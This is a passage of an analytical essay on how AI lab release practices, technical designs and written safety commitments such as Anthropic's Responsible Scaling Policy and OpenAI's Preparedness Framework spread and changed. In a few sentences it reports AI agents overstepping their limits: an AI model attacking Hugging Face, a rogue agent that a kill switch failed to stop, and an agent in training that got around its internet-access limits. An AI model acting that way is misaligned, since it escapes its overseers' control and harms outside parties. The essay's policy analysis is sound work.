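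OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 model in November, and Cameron admitted that the copies had contributed to the decision. The company had seen little sign of the disinformation it feared. That might mean the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Shevlane calls the policy a partial success and estimates that it kept a comparable model from malicious users for four to seven months.

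### Why GPT-3 moved to an API

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper about it in May 2020 but never released the weights. In June it announced an API instead.

The API began as an internal tool that let more of OpenAI's staff experiment with the model. According to Cameron, they soon realised it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and a product would show that the company could make money. Staff also saw the API as a way to finish what they had started with GPT-2. A business that sells access has to stop customers from copying the model, and the same barrier lets it monitor them and cut them off. Shevlane acknowledges that much of this may have begun as a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus.

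The API gave OpenAI controls it had lacked with GPT-2. Developers needed approval before launching each application, and OpenAI could ask for changes, such as requiring users to log in. It banned categories of use, including targeted political messaging. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, too many for anyone to read, so OpenAI built programs to screen them. It also limited each customer's usage and how much the API revealed about the model's predictions, which made it harder to train a copy on the model's answers.

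OpenAI could detect some misuse of its models from the text they produced, but not all of it. In April 2021 OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players of the text game AI Dungeon were using the game to generate sexual stories about children. It asked the game's makers to add a filter, which some players said also blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". The previous summer, a Berkeley student named Liam Porr had posted self-help articles online for two weeks without revealing that GPT-3 had written them. One reached the top of the forum Hacker News. He stopped by choice, and nothing in the text showed that he was misleading his readers.

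Shevlane noticed that OpenAI wrote rules about different dangers once it could approve or refuse individual applications. With GPT-2, it could only decide when to publish each size of the model, and the discussion centred on mass-produced fake text. Its later rules covered medical diagnosis, sorting people by ethnicity and extracting personal information, although GPT-2 could probably have done many of these things. Early technical choices may therefore influence a lab's norms by determining which rules its staff can enforce.

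The API also lasted longer than staged release because GPT-3 was much harder to copy. Leahy now believed that researchers needed an open version, and he helped lead EleutherAI, a volunteer group trying to build one. By February 2022, nearly two years after the GPT-3 paper, EleutherAI's largest model was about a ninth of GPT-3's size. A shortage of chips had limited the group, and nobody had needed to persuade it to hold back. The survival of API-only access in these years is therefore weak evidence of whether other researchers had accepted OpenAI's reasons.

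Commercial and safety aims did not always coincide. Some of OpenAI's researchers worried about starting a race to build bigger models, so they delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and deliberately made it dull. Then the API's first customers shared impressive demonstrations on social media, and public interest rose sharply. Rivals had also learned from the paper that making a model much larger made it much more capable, and restricting access to GPT-3 through an API could not undo that.

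### From application review to ChatGPT

In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 published joint guidance on deploying language models. They advised companies to publish usage rules and enforce them through measures such as filters, monitoring and approval of applications before launch. Anthropic and Google's cloud business were among those that expressed support. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 all sold access through APIs, so the guidance mostly recommended what they could already do.

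That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chat service, and called it the latest step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems. OpenAI had reversed the order it followed with GPT-2, although the term suggests continuity. In 2019 it held back its strongest model while it looked for signs of misuse, whereas it released ChatGPT to the public straight away and got its evidence from how people used it. In March 2023 OpenAI also stopped reviewing applications before launch, and said that better automated monitoring had made this possible. As at the hypothetical lab of Ines and Paul, the API had outlasted the vetting that OpenAI introduced with it, although OpenAI could argue that monitoring served the same purpose.

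Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for iterative deployment at a conference in July 2021. He rejected the idea of building a very powerful system in isolation and launching it once everyone was sure it was safe. Developers cannot foresee every misuse, as OpenAI's staff found with AI Dungeon, but they can correct their mistakes when they release a system through an API. Iterative deployment is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. But Altman said deployment had to be "always under control", and the developer had to be able to pull the system back.

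In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and criticised the company in *The Atlantic*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and reports his argument that this no longer works for more capable systems. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where careful planning and layers of backup keep a single mistake from causing a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* says he was criticising iterative deployment and gives two of his examples: an AI model's attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 and a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself).

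The kill switch is the more damaging example for OpenAI because Altman's argument depends on the developer being able to stop the system. But both failures happened while OpenAI was training or testing its models, before any public launch. They show that keeping a model inside the lab is not necessarily safe, which is a problem for both Altman and his critics. The comparison with nuclear power doesn't settle the matter either, because industries of that kind learned much of what they know from disasters, as Tom's Hardware points out. Robinson could reply that AI companies can adopt those lessons without repeating the accidents. According to Constantin, OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in research and testing, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers. These measures address some of his complaints, but they don't commit the company to the slower planning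 he asked for.

### Restricted access in 2026

The labs have partly returned to releasing their most dangerous capabilities in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. In September OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra more widely but limited its full cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

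Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2019 GPT-2 paper and Clark worked on the model's release. Both later helped found Anthropic, and they may have brought the practice with them. The practice could also be older than any AI lab. Security researchers have long told software makers about flaws before telling the public, and OpenAI's first announcement of GPT-2 described its plan as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security field's name for that custom.

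The years between the two episodes make it less likely that labs simply inherited the practice of restricting first access. From ChatGPT until 2025, the leading labs commonly released their strongest models to the public on the day they announced them, or soon after. If restricted first access had been a settled norm, it should have applied to those models too. It returned when models became good enough at hacking to worry their developers, and in Astra's case OpenAI restricted the hacking functions rather than the whole model. The labs that restricted access were therefore more likely responding to new capabilities than following an earlier practice. They did inherit the means of restricting it, since API access lets a developer open one function to a few testers and another to everybody.

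Government pressure is another possibility. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*, published in July 2026, said the only important question about a new language model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it. This is one columnist's comment on a few months of releases, but to the extent it is true, a limited launch is better evidence of what officials want than of a lab's own norms.

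### The transformer and its eight authors

Technical designs have spread further than release practices, and with less resistance. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues at Google, introduced the transformer, which is now standard in leading models. A transformer compares all the words in a sentence with one another at once, whereas earlier language networks usually read them one at a time.

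For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. To decide how much word *i* should draw on word *j*, it multiplies the query of *i* by the key of *j*, entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides the total by the square root of the list's length, *d*. It then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of *j* for *i* = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ ÷ √d) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all words).

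The output for word *i* is the average of all the values, using these weights. In "The ferry left the harbour after it had loaded", suppose that "it" scores 2 with "ferry", 0 with "harbour" and far below 0 with every other word. The weights are then e² ÷ (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 for "ferry" and 0.12 for "harbour", so "it" takes most of its meaning from "ferry". During training, the network can process every word at the same time, which suits chips that perform thousands of calculations in parallel. "Attention Is All You Need" reports training its larger model in three and a half days on eight such chips.

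Google published the transformer design and its code. It also obtained a patent on the design but is not known to have used the patent to stop a rival lab. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design within a year. All eight authors later left Google, as Steven Levy recounted in *8 Google Employees Invented Modern AI. Here's the Inside Story* (2024).

| Author | After the paper |
|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | Left in 2017 and co-founded the company that became NEAR, a blockchain business |
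| Aidan Gomez | Co-founded Cohere in 2019 |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Joined OpenAI in 2021 |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Co-founded Inceptive, which designs RNA medicines, in 2021 |
| Noam Shazeer | Co-founded Character.AI in 2021 and returned to Google in 2024 |
| Ashish Vaswani | Co-founded Adept, then Essential AI |
| Niki Parmar | Co-founded Adept and Essential AI, then joined Anthropic |
| Llion Jones | Co-founded Sakana AI in 2023 |

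The transformer is a very clear case of a design outlasting its designers' control, though they had little control to begin with, since Google employed them and its managers decided what to publish. At least one of the designers, Jones, would now like to replace it. He said in 2025 that he was "absolutely sick" of transformers and that their success was discouraging people from looking for something better. Like Sholes with his later keyboards, he has not persuaded the industry to switch. Arthur's model offers one reason, since every lab that uses transformers adds to the chips, software and trained engineers that suit them. But a lab can change its network on its own, and many have altered parts of the original, so the core may have lasted simply because nothing has clearly beaten it.

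The transformer came with no deployment norm. Meta has published the weights of some transformers, and OpenAI has sold access to others. The design influenced release indirectly, and probably unintentionally. Because transformers improve so reliably with size, labs built models that few others could afford to copy, and that expense protected OpenAI's API for two years.

### Chat assistants, API formats and the Model Context Protocol

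The chat assistant has closer ties to the labs' founders. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked better. It took about 900 such judgments. OpenAI later applied the idea to GPT-3. People wrote model answers and ranked the system's own attempts, and a second network learnt to give each answer a score *r* that predicted their choices:

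chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. OpenAI then trained the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

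ChatGPT used a similar method, and within months Google, Anthropic and others had assistants on the market. Anthropic and DeepMind had been developing their own before ChatGPT appeared, so they did not simply copy OpenAI, but ChatGPT's success seems to have settled the form of the product. Unlike the transformer, this training method can build in a norm, because the people who rank the answers can reward polite refusals of dangerous requests. But each lab writes its own instructions for these raters, so two labs can use the same method and train their models to refuse quite different things.

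OpenAI's API format spread because it was convenient. In March 2023 the company introduced a format that represents a conversation as a list of messages, each marked as coming from the developer, the user or the assistant. Competitors began to accept requests in the same format, which made it harder to displace but also meant that customers could often leave OpenAI by editing a few lines of code. When OpenAI released a newer format in 2025, it promised to keep supporting the old one. Programs for running downloaded models also accept the old format, so their users get the same interface without OpenAI's monitoring.

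Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 as a shared standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's files. Without such a standard, 10 AI applications and 50 tools could need 500 connectors, one for each pairing. With it, each application and tool needs only one, for a total of 60. OpenAI and Google announced support for the protocol within six months. In December 2025, Anthropic handed it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, giving up sole control.

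The protocol's specification does include a norm, recommending that a person should always be able to refuse when a model asks to use a tool. It also says that the protocol cannot enforce its safety principles, so each company that builds an application decides whether its users will get that choice.

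## Written safety commitments compared across their revisions

When a lab writes down the conditions under which it will hold back a model, outsiders can compare that text with later versions. OpenAI and Anthropic have the longest such records. OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018. Anthropic (2023) issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) three months after Anthropic's policy and replaced it with a second version in April 2025.

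The table compares six of these texts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee who puts the company's policy into practice. Anthropic consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, on changes to the policy.

| Text | Trigger | Required action | Who decides | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to building AGI first | Stop competing and help the rival | Not specified | A rival's lead is the trigger |
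| Anthropic policy 1.0, 2023 | Tests show that a model is near the next danger level and safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay deployment | Board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust | Exception only for an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic policy 2.2, 2025 | A model needs stronger safeguards that Anthropic cannot provide | Use stopgaps; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of equally capable models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic may lower safeguards if a rival passes the same threshold without them |
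| Anthropic policy 3.0, 2026 | A "highly capable" model, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all close rivals have strong safeguards | Delay development and deployment | The same two officers; also the board and Trust if the case rests largely on rivals' risks | No promise to delay if a close rival is careless |
| OpenAI framework, 2023 | Risk above "medium" after safeguards | Do not deploy; stop development if the risk is "critical" | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can overrule | None |
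| OpenAI framework, 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability | Adequate safeguards before deployment; for "Critical", during development too | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards |

In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing if a careful rival took the lead. By 2026, both companies had made some of their precautions depend on what their rivals did.

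### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its Charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its leaders feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions, so they promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, they would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

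It would have been hard to catch OpenAI breaking this promise, because the company left the details to case-by-case agreements and did not name anyone to judge whether a rival was value-aligned or how likely it was to succeed. If a rival announced that it was a year from AGI, OpenAI could disagree. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the promise, alongside the cap on investors' returns, as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome.

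OpenAI left the promise out of a new set of principles in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026). Altman wrote on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology so widely that nobody had the ring. He seems to have shared the Charter's worry about a race, but the Charter's solution was for competitors to support one careful project. The Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise on 24 June, so the company may have stopped relying on it without formally withdrawing it. Its official mission statement is a clearer case. OpenAI changed the statement six times in nine years and removed the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit company, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

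### What happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic built its 2023 policy around AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on biosafety levels. It put its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2, meaning the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

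Anthropic promised to test a model each time its "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power, grew fourfold during training. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute short of real danger. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the danger point. If a warning came before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would pause training.

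Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

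Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The same version introduced a much broader exception, which Anthropic kept in a footnote in version 2.2. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The pledge was now conditional, though the opening did not mention this.

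In two revisions in spring 2025, Anthropic removed obligations shortly before they would have applied. It had promised in 2023 to define level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come grouped in levels. On 14 May it stopped requiring level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, because it thought they added little to the relevant risks. It activated its level 3 safeguards for the first time that month. Both explanations are reasonable, but companies also learn the most about how hard a commitment is to meet shortly before it applies.

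Anthropic dropped the general pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now promises to delay a model only if the model is "highly capable", which at first meant able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In version 2.2, the company had estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years' growth in one would be roughly 1,200-fold (35²).

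Even then, the promise depends on competitors. Suppose Anthropic builds such a model and two rivals are three months behind. If both have strong safeguards, Anthropic must delay until its own are at least as good. If one is careless, Anthropic has not promised to delay. Anthropic still promises unconditionally to maintain its level 3 protections, and it has added regular Risk Reports on its models and a published list of nonbinding safety goals. Version 3.0 contains no promise to keep enough money for a pause.

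### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) said that its tests were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had hoped governments would act as the dangers became clear, but they had moved slowly. It also cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

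Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". It had already known about competition in 2023, when it refused to let rivals' conduct lower its standards, but it had since become less confident that other companies and governments would follow its example.

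*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports another reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could force a costly pause.

Their own first objection is about reputation. Under the old pledge, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal, but it will attract less attention if Anthropic admits in a Risk Report that the risk is high and then justifies the release. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments in the same way without the added transparency, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them. If the problem really is collective action, they argue, the company should be campaigning harder for regulation.

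They nevertheless came to view the revision more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception in the footnote, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last. That conclusion depends heavily on their view that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If there was a real chance that it would have paused, the public lost some protection when the pledge was dropped.

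People also disagree about how firm the pledge ever was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes the change as a move away from "implied" unilateral commitments. That description is fair for the versions with the footnote, but not for the 2023 original, in which Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fell behind.

### The Preparedness Framework

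OpenAI's original framework rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a highly capable model only if safeguards brought its risk down to medium or lower. The new version of the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, found it very unclear what level of assurance against misuse would be enough. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, which makes the change look larger than it was because the old limit already took safeguards into account.

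OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added the exception for competition and attached four conditions to it. OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition is stricter than anything in Anthropic's footnote. Even so, if every lab promised only to be safer than the most careless one, standards could fall a long way without any lab breaking its promise.

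OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would handle the risk through its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He pointed out that OpenAI's earlier "critical" level had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

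### Founders were in charge

Founders were in office for all these revisions. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them. Dario Amodei was chief executive in February 2026, and he and his sister Daniela both sat on the board. Karnofsky had joined only in 2025, but he could not have changed the policy without the founders' approval. At OpenAI, Altman was chief executive and Brockman president when the company rewrote the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and Altman was still in charge when it issued the new principles.

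This is strong evidence against the view that norms weaken only when founders leave. It fits the earlier finding that many Silicon Valley firms changed their blueprints while a founder was still in charge. Founders may still make a difference, because a successor might have dropped the pledge sooner or never made it. It's also unclear whether the founders' purpose survived. Anthropic's founders could say they still want to prevent a catastrophe and have concluded that pausing alone would not do it.

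### Learning or drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for what happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. With each safe return, the damage seemed more acceptable, until the people who wanted to stop a launch had to prove it was unsafe.

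Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI labs are exposed to the same process. They identify four causes: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, an organisational structure that keeps warnings from reaching decision-makers, and the decline of independent oversight. They compare lab-written safety frameworks to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the regulator. Such arrangements can fail even when everyone acts in good faith, because staff can complete every required check while the standard behind the checks gets weaker.

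Barkett and colleagues call their contribution "conceptual rather than empirical". They accept that the revisions to safety frameworks are also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions, and say that researchers still need to code those revisions systematically. Changes should follow new information about safety if labs are learning, and competitive events if they are drifting. Drift should also make procedures more permissive and exceptions for competition more entrenched.

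The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows a rough first comparison of the policy's commitments across its revisions. The table leaves out version 3.3, which mainly refined definitions.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments every six months instead of three; wider exception for competition | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
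| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next safety level in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general pledge to pause | Regular Risk Reports, some with outside review |
| 3.1, April 2026 | | Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances too |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | The Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
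| 3.4, July 2026 | Only 200 or more staff, not all regular staff, must receive unredacted reports | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

Four of these seven revisions went in both directions, so a count supports neither account. A count also wrongly treats the loss of the pledge as equal to a new rule about redactions. The exceptions for competition fit the prediction of drift much better. They began as an emergency measure in 2023, became a general footnote in 2024 and provided the main justification for the policy in 2026. Some other changes look more like learning. For example, Anthropic moved to assessments every six months after finding that the shorter interval made its teams test often rather than thoroughly.

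The timing test that Barkett and colleagues propose may not separate the two explanations well. Competitors release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a release, and new safety findings appear nearly as often. A more informative test might be how often a lab loosens a rule just before the rule would start to constrain it. Anthropic's revisions in spring 2025 would count as evidence of drift on that test.

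### What the labs did in 2026

Written commitments are an unreliable guide to what labs do. They do not show who argued for a change, whether staff followed a rule, or what a lab would do under a rule that no event has yet triggered. Both companies paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, although Anthropic's revisions alone would have led readers to expect less pausing after February of that year.

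On 7 August OpenAI announced it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, which is close to what the framework requires at that level. Later that month OpenAI said it had halted some training for two weeks, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped external hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

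OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The company planned to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

These pauses show that leaders who have weakened a written promise may still stop work when something goes wrong. They do not test the situation that led Anthropic to drop its pledge, in which a careful lab stops for a long time while a careless one catches up. The August pauses covered only part of each lab's work and lasted weeks, and two of the strongest competitors slowed down at about the same time. The pauses also followed break-ins by AI agents, whereas the 2023 pledge was meant to take effect before any harm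 occurred.

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside the labs, for companies to coordinate the pace of development and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei had therefore helped to start a commitment at a lab he had left more than five years earlier. The practice is not yet established. By early October neither company appeared to have published an embedded evaluator's findings. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September that provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

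### From company policy to law

Eleven other companies had adopted safety frameworks by the time Williams and Freund wrote in 2026. Anthropic says its own policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. Williams and Freund also describe company frameworks as a foundation for those laws. The idea also had sources beyond Anthropic's founders. In 2023 the company acknowledged that it was building on work by the researcher Paul Christiano and the testing group ARC Evals, and on proposals that governments were already developing.

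At the May 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Anthropic's 2026 revision is hard to reconcile with that promise, although the companies can change their thresholds.

California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain any material change. A company may still drop a pledge if it publishes the new version and gives its reasons, so the law preserves the practice of writing a framework more than any particular promise in it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both labs now also keep separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, so the company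 could abandon those practices and still comply.

The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with its AI Act, specifies more of the content. Signatories must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they proceed, which is close to the principle behind Anthropic's old pledge. They must also assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, but thirteen months later its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the California law and the European code, included risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

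## Founder departures, staff turnover and staff protest

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic weakened some of their own written commitments while they still ran those companies. Many founders of other labs are no longer there to make such choices. Most of the people who co-founded six leading labs have left, and early employees are now a small minority even at Anthropic, which has kept all its founders.

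### Which founders remain

| Lab | Co-founders | Still there | Who they are | Latest information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | 2 or 3 | Altman and Brockman; Wojciech Zaremba was still there in 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7 | Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Christopher Olah | November 2026 |
| DeepMind | 3 | 2 | Hassabis and Legg | 2025 |
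| xAI | 12 | 1 | Musk | August 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | 6 | 3 | Mira Murati, John Schulman, Lilian Weng | January 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 3 | 2 | Sutskever and Daniel Levy | July 2025 |

Outside Anthropic, fewer than a third of the co-founders remain, and any departures since the dates in the last column would lower that share. Musk, Sutskever and Schulman appear twice because each co-founded OpenAI and later another lab in the table.

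All 11 of Elon Musk's xAI co-founders had left by the end of March 2026, eight of them since January. The headline of Mint's *Elon Musk's xAI has lost all 8 of its original co-founders* is confusing because it leaves out the three who had gone earlier. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk’s xAI founding team fully exits* (2026) links the recent departures to restructuring after xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk, the only remaining founder, said that March that xAI "was not built right first time around", so he was also discarding much of what the founders had built.

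xAI has kept the smallest share of its founders, but Musk still runs it, so the number of founders who remain is a poor measure of their control. Anthropic ties its founders' control to their continued presence. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, its seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, so four can decide an ordinary question. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that founders can sell or give away 98% of their stock before losing that vote. But if fewer than three founders remain in the arrangement for 90 days in a row, the special share lapses after a 450-day transition, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable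 Catastrophic AI Incident*.

### Retention and dilution

Labs do not publish comparable figures on how many employees stay. The best-known estimates come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic would have lost about 11% of its remaining recruits each year (1 − √0.80) and OpenAI about 18%.

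SignalFire infers people's job histories from public sources such as online profiles, which employees may be slow to update. It uses the same data to choose investments and help its start-ups recruit, so its report is partly an advertisement for its database. The percentages also combine researchers with sales staff, and resignations with dismissals.

Andrew Benson, who runs the share-tracking firm Hill.com, told CNN in November 2026 that very few people leave Anthropic, because staff know how much money they would lose by going. Tiền Phong's *Công ty lên sàn chứng khoán* reports his firm's estimate that about 5,100 of the company's 5,300 employees held shares worth over $1 million. Staff who stay for the money may or may not care about the founders' release practices. Anthropic's flotation will make leaving easier, since staff can gradually sell their shares.

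Growth reduces early employees' share of a lab's staff even without any conflict with management. Suppose a lab of 100 people doubles its total headcount each year, while 15% of the remaining original employees leave. After four years, about 52 of them remain (100 × 0.85⁴) among 1,600 employees (100 × 2⁴), or 3%. Most of this decline comes from growth, since the original employees would make up only 6% of the staff even if all 100 had stayed.

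Anthropic has recently grown faster than the imaginary lab. According to Contrary Research, Amodei said in November 2024 that its staff had increased from about 300 to 950 in less than a year. Contrary Research's figures also imply a headcount of about 190 in 2022. By September 2026 Anthropic had about 5,300 staff. Even if nobody had left, the 2022 staff would make up less than 4% of the company, and the staff from the end of 2024 would make up less than a fifth.

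The newcomers also differ from the people they joined. The Geek's *ИИ меняет рынок труда*, a Russian summary of an internal Anthropic report, says that technical departments fell from 61% to 56% of the staff in a year, and that the junior share of new technical recruits fell from 27% to 9%. Experienced recruits are more likely to bring firm habits from other employers, although some of those habits may be cautious. The dilution of early staff matters less for decisions that a few executives make, and Anthropic's founders still hold several of its most senior posts.

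### OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors, founders, staff and largest investor, Microsoft, all tried to determine who would run the company. A non-profit board controlled it and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. Three of the six directors were founders: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The others were the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat.

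On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that day.

Over the weekend the directors talked to Altman about returning, then appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. On Monday, employees began signing a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men unless the board reinstated both and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. By Wednesday Altman had his job back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and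 D'Angelo stayed.

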